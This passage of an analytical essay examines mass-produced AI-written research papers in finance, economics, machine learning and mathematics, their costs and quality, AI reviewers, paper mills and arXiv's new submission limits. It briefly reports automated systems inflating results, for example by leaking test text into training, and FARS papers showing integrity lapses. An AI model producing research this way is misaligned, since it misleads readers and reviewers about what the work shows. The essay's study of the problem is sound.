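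The 380 papers contain only 95 findings, and some of those may be flukes. As with the NHANES papers, when so many candidates are tested, some will pass by luck, perhaps 850 of the 17,074 on a single test. The later tests were stricter, but they used the same stock returns, so a fluke that passed one test was more likely to pass the next. Novy-Marx and Velikov cite earlier research in which predictors kept only about half their power in new data, whether they came from data mining or peer-reviewed papers. On that evidence, the machine's findings may be no less reliable than published ones.

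The explanations are weaker, because the model wrote them to fit results it already had. Researchers call this HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", and the 2025 papers carry the pen name I. M. Harking. Human authors do it too, partly because reviewers often ask for an economic explanation. A model can write several plausible explanations for one result, so plausibility is poor evidence that an explanation is true.

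The claim that the papers are indistinguishable from human work also needs better evidence. Penn State's article doesn't describe any test of whether readers could tell them from human-written papers, and in 2025 Novy-Marx and Velikov were still considering whether to have finance professors evaluate them.

### A submission to a workshop

With the organisers' permission, Clune and colleagues submitted three papers written by their system, The AI Scientist, to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the team's three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. The team withdrew it, as planned in advance, but the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it otherwise. The other two fell short of the standard for acceptance.

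The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three average papers were submitted to the workshop, there would be about a 22% chance that at most one was accepted, so the result can't show whether the machine's papers were worse than average. The team's own researchers judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and that none met the main conference's.

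Nobody edited the papers, but people chose which work to take forward. The system generated 161 ideas, and the team selected three papers from 30 attempts at experiments and 37 drafts. They discarded experiments with faulty code or a design that didn't test the stated idea, and drafts with missing figures or broken citations. Clune and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, along with many others, at greater cost. But submitting all 37 drafts would probably have led to a success rate much lower than one in three.

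### Policy evaluations from Zurich

Most public policies never receive a rigorous evaluation. David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich launched a project called Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE) to test whether AI could evaluate them, according to Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026). Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* describes a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that chooses a question, downloads public data, writes the analysis code and drafts the paper, and eleven other models that rank ideas, check the code for invented data and review the drafts. Zampa's *Following the Crowd* (2026) reports that APE had produced 1,000 papers by 13 April 2026.

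Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compares the papers in pairs without being told which are AI-generated. It compares each pair in both orders, to offset any bias towards the paper shown first. Some of the papers are human-written, from the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. Li (2026) reports in *The Ideation Bottleneck* that the human papers won 82.9% of their comparisons.

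Li tried to separate the quality of the ideas from the quality of the execution in 912 APE papers and 41 human ones. Two models trained on past publication decisions rated a short summary of each idea, and Gemini graded the full papers on their methods, data and writing.

| | APE papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance that the idea is "exceptional" | 16.5% | 47.1% |
| Average score for execution, out of 5 | 3.84 | 4.38 |
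| Share comparing places or groups before and after a policy change | 74% | 24% |

Li attributes about 71% of the gap in quality to ideas. Only seven APE papers (0.8%) beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. If the two qualities were unrelated, about a quarter of human papers would.

The models' ratings of ideas are rough. They were trained to predict the prestige of the journal that would publish an idea, which isn't quite the same as the idea's value. Their ratings of the APE ideas also differed, with one model giving them an average 31% chance of being exceptional and the other 2%. Both rated the human ideas higher, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap between human and APE ideas.

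The human papers also came from two of the field's leading journals, and an author who needs ten articles in recognised journals doesn't have to compete with papers of that standard. A comparison with papers from ordinary journals would be a better test of whether APE's papers could get someone promoted.

AI did much better in a study by Serafin Grundl that gave AI agents and human economists the same questions. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) reports that both groups reached similar median estimates and that AI reviewers ranked all three AI systems above the humans. The difference from APE's results is more likely to be because Grundl's agents didn't have to find a question worth asking than because AI reviewers favour AI work, since APE's judge usually preferred the human papers. It may also have contributed that the human papers in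 the APE comparison were a far more select group.

Zampa found that APE papers scored better when they resembled a large body of existing economics research. The human papers showed no such pattern, but 41 papers are too few to be confident of the difference, and the AI judge may simply be biased toward familiar subjects. If the pattern is real, such a system would produce its best papers on well-studied questions, where another paper is likely to add the least.

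### A run that kept its failures

Tang and colleagues' system, FARS, aims to write papers that each test a single hypothesis, and a negative result counts as a finished paper. The team published the weak papers along with the strong ones, and volunteers wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the 166. The reviewers found some strong work, but common problems included narrow experiments, weak methods and lapses in research integrity. The narrowness is partly deliberate, since the designers wanted small, focused contributions.

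These reviews weren't blind, because the volunteers had agreed to assess FARS's output. Two of the roughly 55 reviewers were also developers of the system. Still, the exercise shows that a machine can write papers faster than people review them. FARS wrote its papers in about 17 days, and the volunteers needed 23 days to review most of them.

*MLReplicate* (2026) found lower quality in another test, which gave 37 papers from several automated systems to three AI reviewers. No system averaged more than 2 out of 4 on the reviewers' measures of quality.

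### The cost of each paper

The experiments differ greatly in how much work they left to people and how much computing they used.

| Experiment | Papers | Cost per paper | Time | Human input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance papers, later version | 380 | – | About 2 minutes each | Chose the subject and built the tests |
| The AI Scientist, with starting code | 12–37 per run | About $10–15 | About 12 hours per run | Wrote the starting code |
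| The AI Scientist, workshop version | 3 chosen from 37 drafts | – | Up to 15 hours each | Chose ideas, experiments and drafts |
| APE | 1,000 by April 2026 | – | – | Built the system |
| FARS | 166 | About $1,120 | One every 2.5 hours | Suggested nine topics |

The lowest costs leave out computing hardware. Using DeepSeek Coder, an inexpensive model, The AI Scientist produced 28 papers in one run for about $10, or 36 cents each. But a run also occupied eight powerful graphics processors (GPUs) for around 12 hours, which $10 wouldn't cover. Renting them at an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour would add about $9 per paper. The papers were also poor, averaging 2.6 from the team's AI reviewer on a scale where 5 is a borderline acceptance.

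FARS had 160 GPUs, so each paper could have used up to 400 GPU-hours, which helps explain the much higher price. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, argues that anyone making claims about them should disclose the budget, since a system may look better only because it spent more.

An author can also pay to improve an existing paper. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that runs new experiments and revises a paper over five rounds of AI review, for about $65 and nine hours of computing. In the first four of ten randomly selected examples, it fixed 21 of 28 weaknesses in execution but only one of six in the underlying idea. The sample is tiny, but the result fits Li's finding that ideas are the harder part.

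These costs can replace the $50 assumed in the earlier example, where an acceptance was worth $2,000 to the author. A $15 paper is then worth submitting if it has more than a 0.75% chance of acceptance, while a $1,120 paper needs a 56% chance. A $65 revision has to raise the chance by at least 3.25 percentage points. Checking a paper can easily cost more than producing it. If the author spends two hours checking the $15 paper, at $50 an hour, that adds $100 to the cost and raises the required chance to 5.75%.

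### Whether reviewers can spot unsound papers

The workshop experiment is weak evidence on this, because Clune and colleagues had already removed the papers with the most obvious faults. Some of the system's other mistakes would have been hard to see in a finished paper. For example, in experiments on predicting text, it sometimes leaked the upcoming text to the model it was training, which made the results look better than they were. A reviewer would probably have to inspect the code to notice.

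The team also tested an AI reviewer on papers from real conferences. On ICLR papers from 2025, it was right about 66% of the time, with accepted and rejected papers weighted equally. In an experiment at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, two human committees independently judged the same papers. They did as well as the AI but made the opposite mistakes.

| | Accepts papers the conference accepted | Accepts papers the conference rejected |
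|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer | 83% | 52% |
| Second human committee | 48% | 17% |

In the earlier dilution example, a journal received 300 good papers and 1,700 weak ones after a surge. At the AI reviewer's acceptance rates, the journal would accept 249 good papers and 884 weak ones, so 78% of the published papers would be weak. At the human committee's rates, 67% would be weak. Neither figure is a forecast, since a paper that a conference rejects isn't necessarily weak. Still, an AI reviewer that matches humans in average accuracy could filter poorly when most submissions are weak.

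In a separate comparison, telling the AI to reject papers when uncertain cut its acceptance of papers the conference had rejected from 45% to 18%. It also raised its rejection of papers the conference had accepted from 15% to 41%. A journal that used AI to screen papers would have to decide which mistake was worse.

The economist Alexis Akira Toda asked several AI models to check four published papers in economic theory, each with an error that he had helped identify or correct. According to Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. The best one, ChatGPT Pro, sometimes constructed counterexamples and corrected proofs. Some models may have seen discussions of the errors in their training data, so even this modest result could overstate their ability. The errors were hard to find,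 however, since peer reviewers had also missed them.

Invented references are easier to check. *Spark-to-Paper* (2026) found that 91–96% of the citations in papers from earlier automated systems were valid, so a paper with 40 references would have about two to four invalid ones. Software could catch many of them, but an author could use the same software to remove them before submitting.

None of these experiments directly tests whether reviewers can separate sound AI-generated papers from unsound ones. Researchers could test this by planting errors in half of a set of sound AI-generated papers and giving the whole set to reviewers who don't know which papers were altered. Some of the errors should be in the code or data, because reviewers might never find those by reading the text, even carefully. A second set of sound papers could address questions of varying importance, to test whether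 reviewers reject trivial work when they can't find a mistake.

### Demonstrations and everyday use

The experiments show that mass production is feasible in fields where the data are available online or the work can be done entirely on a computer. They can't show how many academics mass-produce papers or why. The people running the experiments wanted to study or demonstrate a system, and none needed the papers for a promotion. They may also have had skills and computing power that a typical academic lacks.

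In *Reflections on vibe researching*, the economist Joshua Gans describes an experiment closer to everyday research. He worked mainly with AI and carefully checked the mathematics, but still pursued lower-quality ideas because he had cut other people out of the process. Peer review exposed the ideas' weaknesses. Gans expects any flood of papers to be temporary and the long-run quantity to change little, because human judgement will remain scarce. That may hold for authors who learn from rejection, but someone who needs a certain number of papers could keep submitting until enough are accepted.

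The experiments also understate what AI can do in late 2026. The workshop submission dates from 2025, and APE had written its first 1,000 papers by April 2026. Clune and colleagues found that newer models produced better papers, at least according to their own AI reviewer, and Velikov says that current agents write much better papers than the agents in his study did. If a newer system were as good at finding questions as Grundl's agents were at answering them, the gap between APE's papers and those in leading journals could shrink considerably.

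## Mathematics, where the added papers may be correct

Reviewers of most AI-written papers worry first about whether the results are true. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof step by step, which removes much of that worry. Mathematicians also write many problem-solving papers, which answer a stated question, for example by proving a conjecture. AI could let authors produce these in bulk, and all of them could be correct but of little use.

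### Correct papers for sale

Dolores-Cuenca, who works on mathematics and AI at Yonsei University, describes how a paper mill might do this. It would train software to recognise important mathematical questions and generate a long list of them. Other software would try to answer them all. It could fail on most, since a failure uses only computing time and is never published. Another program could formalise the proofs (translate them into a language that a computer can check) and discard any with errors. The mill would then sell authorship of the finished papers.

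Investigators catch ordinary paper mills through faults such as recycled images, but these papers would have none. Journals don't check whether authors know what is in their papers, let alone whether they bought them. AI-text detectors wouldn't help, because a buyer could rewrite the paper. Dolores-Cuenca asked experts about the idea at two events in 2026, expecting to hear that it was impossible. Some thought it plausible within a few years and couldn't suggest a way for journals to detect it. These informal conversations are weak evidence of timing, but some of the experts already had students working on software to predict important problems.

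A mathematician could also run the whole process to add papers to their own CV. Nobody would buy anything, and the mathematician would deceive no one if they disclosed how they produced the papers.

Dolores-Cuenca objects mainly to buyers getting credit they haven't earned. He assumes the questions are important, so his scenario doesn't by itself lead to papers on minor problems. Whether authors would settle for minor problems depends on how much different problems cost to solve and how institutions reward the answers.

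### The supply of proofs

AI systems solved a series of famous problems in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, describes two more cases. The AI model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, and in September OpenAI announced that it had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. In between, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Willison (2026) reports that the company said each of the ten cost under $2,000, but didn't say how many other problems it had spent as much on without success.

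*Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes First Proof, a project that is a better guide than famous problems to the papers that fill most CVs. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but never posted online. For seven of them, at least one of four AI systems produced an acceptable solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

Weinreich gives an even more ordinary example. Ronnie Cheng had finished a paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics, and before releasing the paper he gave the problem to an AI system called Danus. Danus wrote an equivalent proof without access to Cheng's. Weinreich considers the paper typical of research mathematics in that only highly trained specialists could follow it. In both tests, though, people already knew that the problem had a solution within reach. Nobody would know this in advance about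 questions that software invents itself.

Harlev (2026) reports in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* that monthly arXiv submissions have almost doubled since 2025 in the most affected fields of mathematics, including combinatorics. He doesn't know how much of the increase comes from poor papers and how much from faster solutions to worthwhile problems, but he expects poor papers to account for at least some of it.

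### The release of 6 October

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI put 722 AI-generated papers online at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers address 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems the company gave its model. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and has solved special cases of another 27%. Within days it withdrew three papers and repaired 14 others.

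By Leech and colleagues' count, the results include 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who thought one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics.

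Publication counts had little to do with the release, since OpenAI wasn't seeking promotion and didn't submit the papers to journals. But the figures help to show which problems an author with such tools would choose. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. Suppose an attempt costs $300 whether or not it succeeds. At the release's success rate of 9%, solving a major problem costs about $3,200. At First Proof's rate of 70%, solving an ordinary research problem costs about $430. An author who receives $2,000 for any published paper would lose money on major problems. Ordinary ones would be profitable even if only one attempt in five succeeded. Counting papers therefore discourages authors from attempting major problems, which they would have a reason to attempt if a university hired on the strength of a single great theorem.

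Mathematicians' first reactions ranged from wonder to fury. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that the zeta function result had seemed like "complete science fiction". Henry Wilton compares the release to a tsunami and expects the proofs to take months to check. He argues that open problems give a field long-term goals and a way to measure progress, and that OpenAI used them up for its own financial interests. He also complains that the company hadn't shared its failure rate, although TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had attempted about 4,000 problems.

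The French Mathematical Society (Société Mathématique de France) responded on 20 October with *Communiqué Sur l'avenir de la recherche mathématique* (2026), which accuses OpenAI of sweeping aside the field's standards of authorship, citation and exposition for publicity. The society refuses to let mathematicians become a registry that certifies private companies' sometimes slapdash proofs. It also criticises its own community's long-standing and vain race to publish, which it says AI could amplify to the point of absurdity. It wants mathematicians to agree on new hiring and evaluation practices and to support young colleagues and those without secure jobs, but it doesn't propose specific rules.

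OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians, which surveyed opinion, received more than 600 replies, and then set out its position in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group recommends submitting a paper to a journal in the usual way if a responsible mathematician fully understands it. For proofs that nobody understands yet, it wants AI companies to use independent repositories, disclose their prompts, costs and failures, formalise as many proofs as possible, and help pay for the work of understanding them. OpenAI followed the group's advice to publish promptly, but Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs.

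### What mathematicians want from a proof

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London supported releasing the results before anyone had checked them. According to *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文* (王, 2026), he thinks people waste resources when they keep working on a theorem that already has a proof. If mathematics is mainly a search for answers, it is hard to object to getting hundreds of them at once.

Tao regards finding a proof as the first of five stages. Someone then has to verify it and explain it clearly. Other mathematicians have to absorb it into their own work, and eventually someone reworks it for textbooks, often in a more general form. When proofs were scarce, the number of solved problems was a reasonable measure of progress, because people who solved a hard problem usually did much of the later work too. AI speeds up the early stages far more than the later ones, so Tao expects proofs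 to accumulate faster than people can check, explain or absorb them.

Tao mentions a website for Erdős's problems that holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for. More than a month after OpenAI's release, Karagila (2026) reported in *Disarming the AI Bomb* that most people he had talked to were in no particular rush to read the papers. Some mathematicians are trying to catch up, and Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, describes a shared repository, announced on Tao's blog, where specialists can correct and annotate OpenAI's write-ups.

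Tao wants mathematicians to get less credit for being first to prove a result and more for explaining and refereeing. Weinreich, who opposes any use of AI in mathematics, doubts that checking large numbers of machine-written papers will ever be prestigious, because the work sounds boring. He also points out that Tao disclosed that his own published explanation of the Jacobian counterexample reported ideas generated by AI. If machines can both find and explain proofs, explaining may not remain a human speciality for long.

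Weinreich argues that a paper's main purpose is to certify that its author has practised mathematics and fully understood some piece of it. As evidence, he notes that seminar organisers invite mathematicians to speak about whatever they last proved, however important it is. On this view, a paper on a minor question is worth having if its author learned something by writing it, and a machine's proof of a major theorem may have little mathematical value.

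The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) deals more directly with incentives. It grew out of a conference in the Netherlands in September 2025, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. It warns that institutions may start to reward the use of AI for its own sake, and that researchers may choose problems because a machine can solve them. This would disadvantage people who lack access to the best models or refuse to use them. The recommendations cover disclosure, attribution and peer review, but they don't include a call for universities to stop counting papers. That change would do more to discourage authors from choosing easy problems.

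*When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (Lehalle, 2026) argues that a paper also communicates a choice of problem and a chain of reasoning. For example, one proof of the Pythagorean theorem cuts up areas and another uses similar triangles, and each connects the theorem to different ideas. A good paper also shows which steps other people could reuse and which ones limit the result. An author who asks AI for any valid proof may get one in which every step limits the result, possibly without anyone noticing.

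Lehalle doubts that AI can produce a whole paper on its own, because mathematicians supplied the questions for the famous AI proofs. He accepts that someone could build software to search for problems, but argues that its designers would still be choosing them. That wouldn't stop a mill from selling the results. The automated economics papers from Zurich suggest that good questions are hard to generate, since they fell further behind human work on ideas than on execution. But a mill needs only publishable questions, and it could take them from existing papers. Erdős alone posed thousands, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

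### What formal proofs leave for referees

Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs. A program checks that every step follows from axioms or earlier results. About 42% of the papers in the October release came with a complete Lean proof, so a referee could accept their reasoning without reading it.

The referee would still have to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. If a badly defined term meant that no object satisfied a theorem's conditions, Lean would still accept the theorem. This check is usually much shorter than reading the proof. The formal statement of the zeta function result takes up nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function. For OpenAI's ten August results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader has to compare twelve statements instead of working through 249 pages.

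Lean can't check whether a result is new or gives proper credit to earlier work. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the main step in one of OpenAI's proofs combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The company's announcement seemed to overlook those papers, though its mathematicians tried to credit them in the paper. A referee needs to know the field well to notice such an omission.

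Papers without formal proofs may also be getting more reliable. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger compares the results of searching arXiv papers for counterexamples to their claims. Before August 2026, 5.95% of 656 papers had an error that required reworking a central claim. In August and September, 1.46% of 137 did. That is only two papers, but the earlier rate would have produced about eight. Gehrunger says many colleagues now run their drafts through AI before posting them, which could explain the fall, but so could a different mix of papers.

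AI and formal proofs can greatly reduce the work of checking a paper, but not the work of deciding whether a correct paper deserves publication. If checking the steps takes three-quarters of a referee's time, formal proofs that removed this work would cut the load to a quarter, and a fourfold increase in submissions would restore it. *Could A.I. be good for scientists but bad for science?* (2026) describes a similar worry from the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, that the effort needed to write polished, correct papers is falling faster than the effort needed to judge their importance.

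Formal proofs could make weak papers harder to reject, because referees would have no error to point to and authors can easily dispute the claim that a paper isn't interesting.

### Whether journals would publish them

Mathematics journals already reject papers that are correct but dull. Lehalle recalls that when he discussed two of his papers with referees and editors, they talked about how to present the ideas, and nobody questioned the proofs. He also quotes the mathematician André Joyal, who in 2018 looked forward to computers checking proofs because referees could then concentrate on whether a result was interesting. Selective journals could therefore turn away most minor papers if they had enough editors and referees to judge them. Most of these journals don't charge authors, so they also have no financial reason to accept more.

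However, judging whether a result is interesting may become harder. If a paper answers a question that another mathematician published, that is some evidence that somebody cared about the answer. An author's choice to spend months solving it was further evidence. Both are weak evidence if software has collected open questions from hundreds of papers and tried them all.

The added papers are more likely to appear in megajournals that charge authors, and a megajournal whose policy is to judge only soundness would have no reason to reject a correct paper.

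Editors may not get as far as judging whether a paper is interesting. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reports that they are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet, and ESAIM: Probability and Statistics has temporarily stopped taking submissions. Some mathematicians would prefer to abandon the current publishing system. Goldman (2026) argues in *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?* that we don't, and Morris (2026), in *Let’s stop writing papers…*, wants mathematicians to share their work in more varied forms. But few people without a permanent job can risk stopping while universities still require papers.

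### Minor results as a stock for later use

A reader who commented on Dolores-Cuenca's letter was relaxed about software that "spits out useful science", because nobody can reliably predict which results will be useful. Mathematics has many examples of this unpredictability. Authors often prove theorems by assuming an unproved statement, and the zeta function result removed the need for that assumption in many cases at once.

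AI may also find uses for specialised papers where people would have missed them. Roman Sauer, another contributor to the collection of reactions, had used an unusual construction in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert later extended it. Both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be further apart. He was stunned, and concluded that mathematicians should expand their idea of what they do instead of retreating to whatever machines can't do yet. Neither paper was necessarily minor, but both became useful far from their original subject.

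However, if AI can prove a minor result cheaply, people can wait to prove it until they need it. Suppose a proof costs $430 and there is a 1% chance that anyone will ever use it. Having it ready saves $4.30 on average, which would pay for about five minutes of a referee's time at $50 an hour. At a 10% chance it saves $43, which is still less than an hour's pay. This leaves out the possibility that a published theorem will give somebody an idea they wouldn't otherwise have had, which is probably the best reason to keep a large stock of proved results.

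Minor results don't need to be published in journals, because a searchable repository of formal proofs would let people and machines reuse them without taking up referees' time. The fact that a result might be useful in 20 years also doesn't justify promoting its author now.

### Whether employers would go on counting them

In *The Weimar of knowledge*, Gilestro (2026) compares the growth in papers to hyperinflation. He thinks many AI-generated papers are probably correct but irrelevant or redundant, and expects papers to become worthless as a sign of merit. Readers would then focus mainly on institutions with established reputations, making it harder for unknown researchers to get noticed. But promotion rules don't adjust automatically the way prices do. Tribhuvan University's ten-article requirement, for instance, will stand until the university changes it, however easy articles become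 to write.

Harlev used AI to solve an open problem in queueing theory, then spent three weeks with his adviser finding a proof that made the main idea clear, worrying that someone else would publish first. Under the current rewards, an author who skips this work can move straight on to the next problem, so anyone competing for the same jobs has to hurry too, even if they would rather take their time. Harlev wants hiring committees to state in this year's job listings which activities they will reward, without waiting for the whole field to agree. A department can do this alone, although its applicants will probably also be applying to departments that still count papers.

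In *Hostages*, Mordecki (2026) thinks that building a career on refereed papers is no longer feasible, and wants committees to put quality before quantity. He leaves open how they should assess mathematical ability without a list of publications. As part of an answer, Tao suggests that authors should publish a result only if they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Dolores-Cuenca cautions that a poor talk may only mean that the speaker is nervous, inexperienced or struggling with the language. A good talk isn't conclusive either, because someone who bought a paper could study it until they understood it. They would then have the understanding that Weinreich wants papers to certify, but would still be claiming a discovery they didn't make.

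Weinreich proposes replacing authorship with co-ownership. Anyone who showed the understanding expected of an author could claim a share in a paper, even years after publication. People would have little reason to buy a paper, because learning an existing one would earn the same credit. But he admits that assessing this understanding would take an immense amount of time, since explaining a whole paper to a sceptical audience can take an entire graduate course. A university might manage a shorter assessment for the last few candidates for a job, but not for every paper on every applicant's list.

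## Limits, fees and closures

Universities set the rewards for publishing, so journals, conferences and preprint servers have little power over them. But they can control how many papers they take in. arXiv, for example, has tightened its rules four times in about a year.

### arXiv's first three restrictions

In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles (which survey existing research) and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. The Decoder reports that moderators were facing a surge of review articles that were probably AI-generated and offered little original insight. arXiv had never officially accepted either kind of paper, but its moderators used to let them in at their discretion. Ordinary research papers were unaffected. The Decoder reports that arXiv may extend the rule to other fields.

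A review article needs no data or experiments, so it is one of the easiest papers to write with a language model. The detection methods compared earlier attributed about 20% of computer science reviews on arXiv to AI. At that rate, arXiv's rule that reviews must pass peer review before posting delays four human-written reviews for every AI-generated one. The rule also gives journals more work, because a moderator can reject a review article in minutes, while a journal usually needs an editor and two reviewers to accept one. Students who rely on review articles to learn a subject may wait months for the good ones.

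Next, in January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author; previously, an academic email address had been enough (Gault, 2026). The requirement is easy to meet for a doctoral student whose supervisor posts on arXiv, but much harder for someone at a university where nobody does, a situation that is probably more common in poor countries. It doesn't affect established authors, even those who post a paper every week.

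In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson. Examples in CERN Courier (2026) include references to papers that don't exist and leftover instructions from the model to fill in the real numbers.

Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The volume of submissions supports their doubt. If only 2% of the papers from September 2026 contained an invented reference, arXiv would have had about 800 cases to handle that month. Someone would have to check each one, because a badly garbled reference to a real paper can look like an invented one.

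However, Sigurðsson has said that the penalty is largely meant to stop novices and bad actors from trying repeatedly. Before the ban, authors lost almost nothing by uploading another paper after moderators rejected one. A ban can discourage repeated attempts even if most offenders avoid it, and it threatens prolific authors more than people who post once a year. It does not address trivial papers with accurate references.

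arXiv holds each author responsible for everything in a paper, which is demanding for large collaborations. If it bans everyone on the author list, one member's unchecked paragraph could shut out hundreds of people who never saw it.

### Two papers a month

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two new submissions per calendar month. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematics forum Mathstodon, summarised the main terms, and 闻 went through the finer points:

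- The limit covers all subject categories together, so an author can't submit two papers in each.
- A rejected paper still counts, because a moderator has spent time on it.
- A paper doesn't count if the submitter deletes it before arXiv announces it.
- Only the person who submits a paper uses up a place. Their co-authors keep both of theirs.
- arXiv makes no exceptions for conference deadlines or for authors with a backlog, and advises them to plan ahead.

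Since 2024, arXiv has also had a separate limit of three active submissions at a time. After a paper's fifth version, arXiv allows one replacement a week. It can also ask individual authors to submit less.

Boboris attributes the cap to the loss of a natural limit on how many papers a person could write. Moderators could once deal individually with anyone far above the usual rate, but it is no longer obvious what rate is suspicious. 闻 mentions the researcher Raphael Wimmer, who took 54 seconds to write up an experiment he had never done, using an AI tool. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it works out what to expect of authors who use AI and improves its moderation tools.

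The moderators' workload is the more immediate reason. arXiv has about 300 volunteer moderators, according to *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026). September's submissions averaged roughly 135 per moderator, or six every weekday. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told the press that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Gault quotes him as saying that this could delay other people's papers for days or weeks.

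A limit of two papers a month still allows an author to post 24 a year, more than the 20 that academics with AI write in Jiang's simulation. Someone who needed ten articles to become a professor at Tribhuvan University could post preprints of all ten in five months. The cap therefore restricts only extreme output and does little to reduce the ordinary pressure to publish. If SSRN had had the same rule, Nicholas Polson could have posted 16 papers by the end of August 2026, or 32 by taking turns with Vadim Sokolov, instead of 258.

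### The record in October

arXiv received 42,152 submissions in the first month of the cap, a record, and 4.4% more than in September. Both months had 22 weekdays, so the extra day in October explains little of the increase. At the average growth rate of the previous two years, October would have brought about 41,500 submissions. On that comparison the cap had no visible effect.

But October is often a busy month for arXiv. In 2024, submissions rose by roughly 17% from September to October. The same increase in 2026 would have brought about 47,000 submissions, some 5,000 more than arXiv received. One earlier year is weak evidence, particularly since conference deadlines move. Authors may also have rushed out papers in September for other reasons. Still, it's too early to conclude from the record number of submissions that the cap failed.

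A cap on individuals could never have reduced the total by much, because most people don't submit three papers in a month. Suppose 34,200 people submit 40,000 papers between them:

| Papers per person | People | Papers without a cap | Papers with a cap of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 3,500 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 3 or more | 700 | 3,000 | 1,400 |
| Total | 34,200 | 40,000 | 38,400 |

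These numbers are invented, but any distribution in which few people submit more than two papers gives a similar result. The cap removes 1,600 papers, or 4%, and at recent growth rates arXiv would be back at 40,000 in about six weeks. Some of the 1,600 would only be delayed. An author who finished six papers in September and none afterwards could post them all by the end of November.

The saving in moderators' time could be larger. If each of the 1,600 papers took five times as long to handle as an ordinary one, they would account for 17% of the work. arXiv's monthly total also seems to leave out rejected papers, so the number posted could rise while the number moderators have to read falls. The number of support tickets and the time authors wait would be better measures of whether the cap is working.

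Co-authors can also take turns submitting. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blog, expects large collaborations to get around the limit this way. A team of five could post ten papers a month, while someone who works alone could post only two. This gives prolific authors a reason to add a colleague's name in exchange for the use of one of that colleague's submissions. A paper mill hardly needs to adapt, since each customer can submit the paper they bought. The endorsement rule helps by making it harder to open new accounts just to get more submissions.

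arXiv could measure most of this from its own records. It knows who submitted each paper, including the rejected ones, so it could compare people who used to submit three or more a month with people who submitted two. If the first group's co-authors suddenly started submitting in October, that would show how much of the reduction was only apparent.

### Objections from prolific authors

Some prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there were explanations for their output. A high count can have an innocent cause. Someone who uploads papers for a whole research group will look prolific even if they write very little. Under the new rule, the group has to divide that job among its members.

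Avasthi objects to the reasoning behind the cap. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory may get from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi considers this human science as long as people choose the questions and judge the results. arXiv based its limit on volunteers' time, so the amount of science entering the record depends on how many papers volunteers can handle rather than how much research people are doing.

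Cutts defends slowing down, arguing that publishing more isn't the same as making progress. She compares the cap to a penpal app that deliberately delays letters. The delay made her think about what was worth saying, since she couldn't send a quick correction. The cap similarly makes an author with ten papers ready choose among them, but it doesn't delay someone with a single bad paper.

Avasthi is right about how arXiv arrived at the limit, but somebody has to read the papers, and an unlimited queue would also delay the fast, careful researchers Avasthi has in mind. The stronger complaint is that the limit is the same for everyone. arXiv could raise it for authors whose papers moderators have rarely rejected. This would preserve most of the time the limit saves moderators, but newcomers would start with the smallest allowance, giving established authors another advantage.

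### Annual quotas at journals
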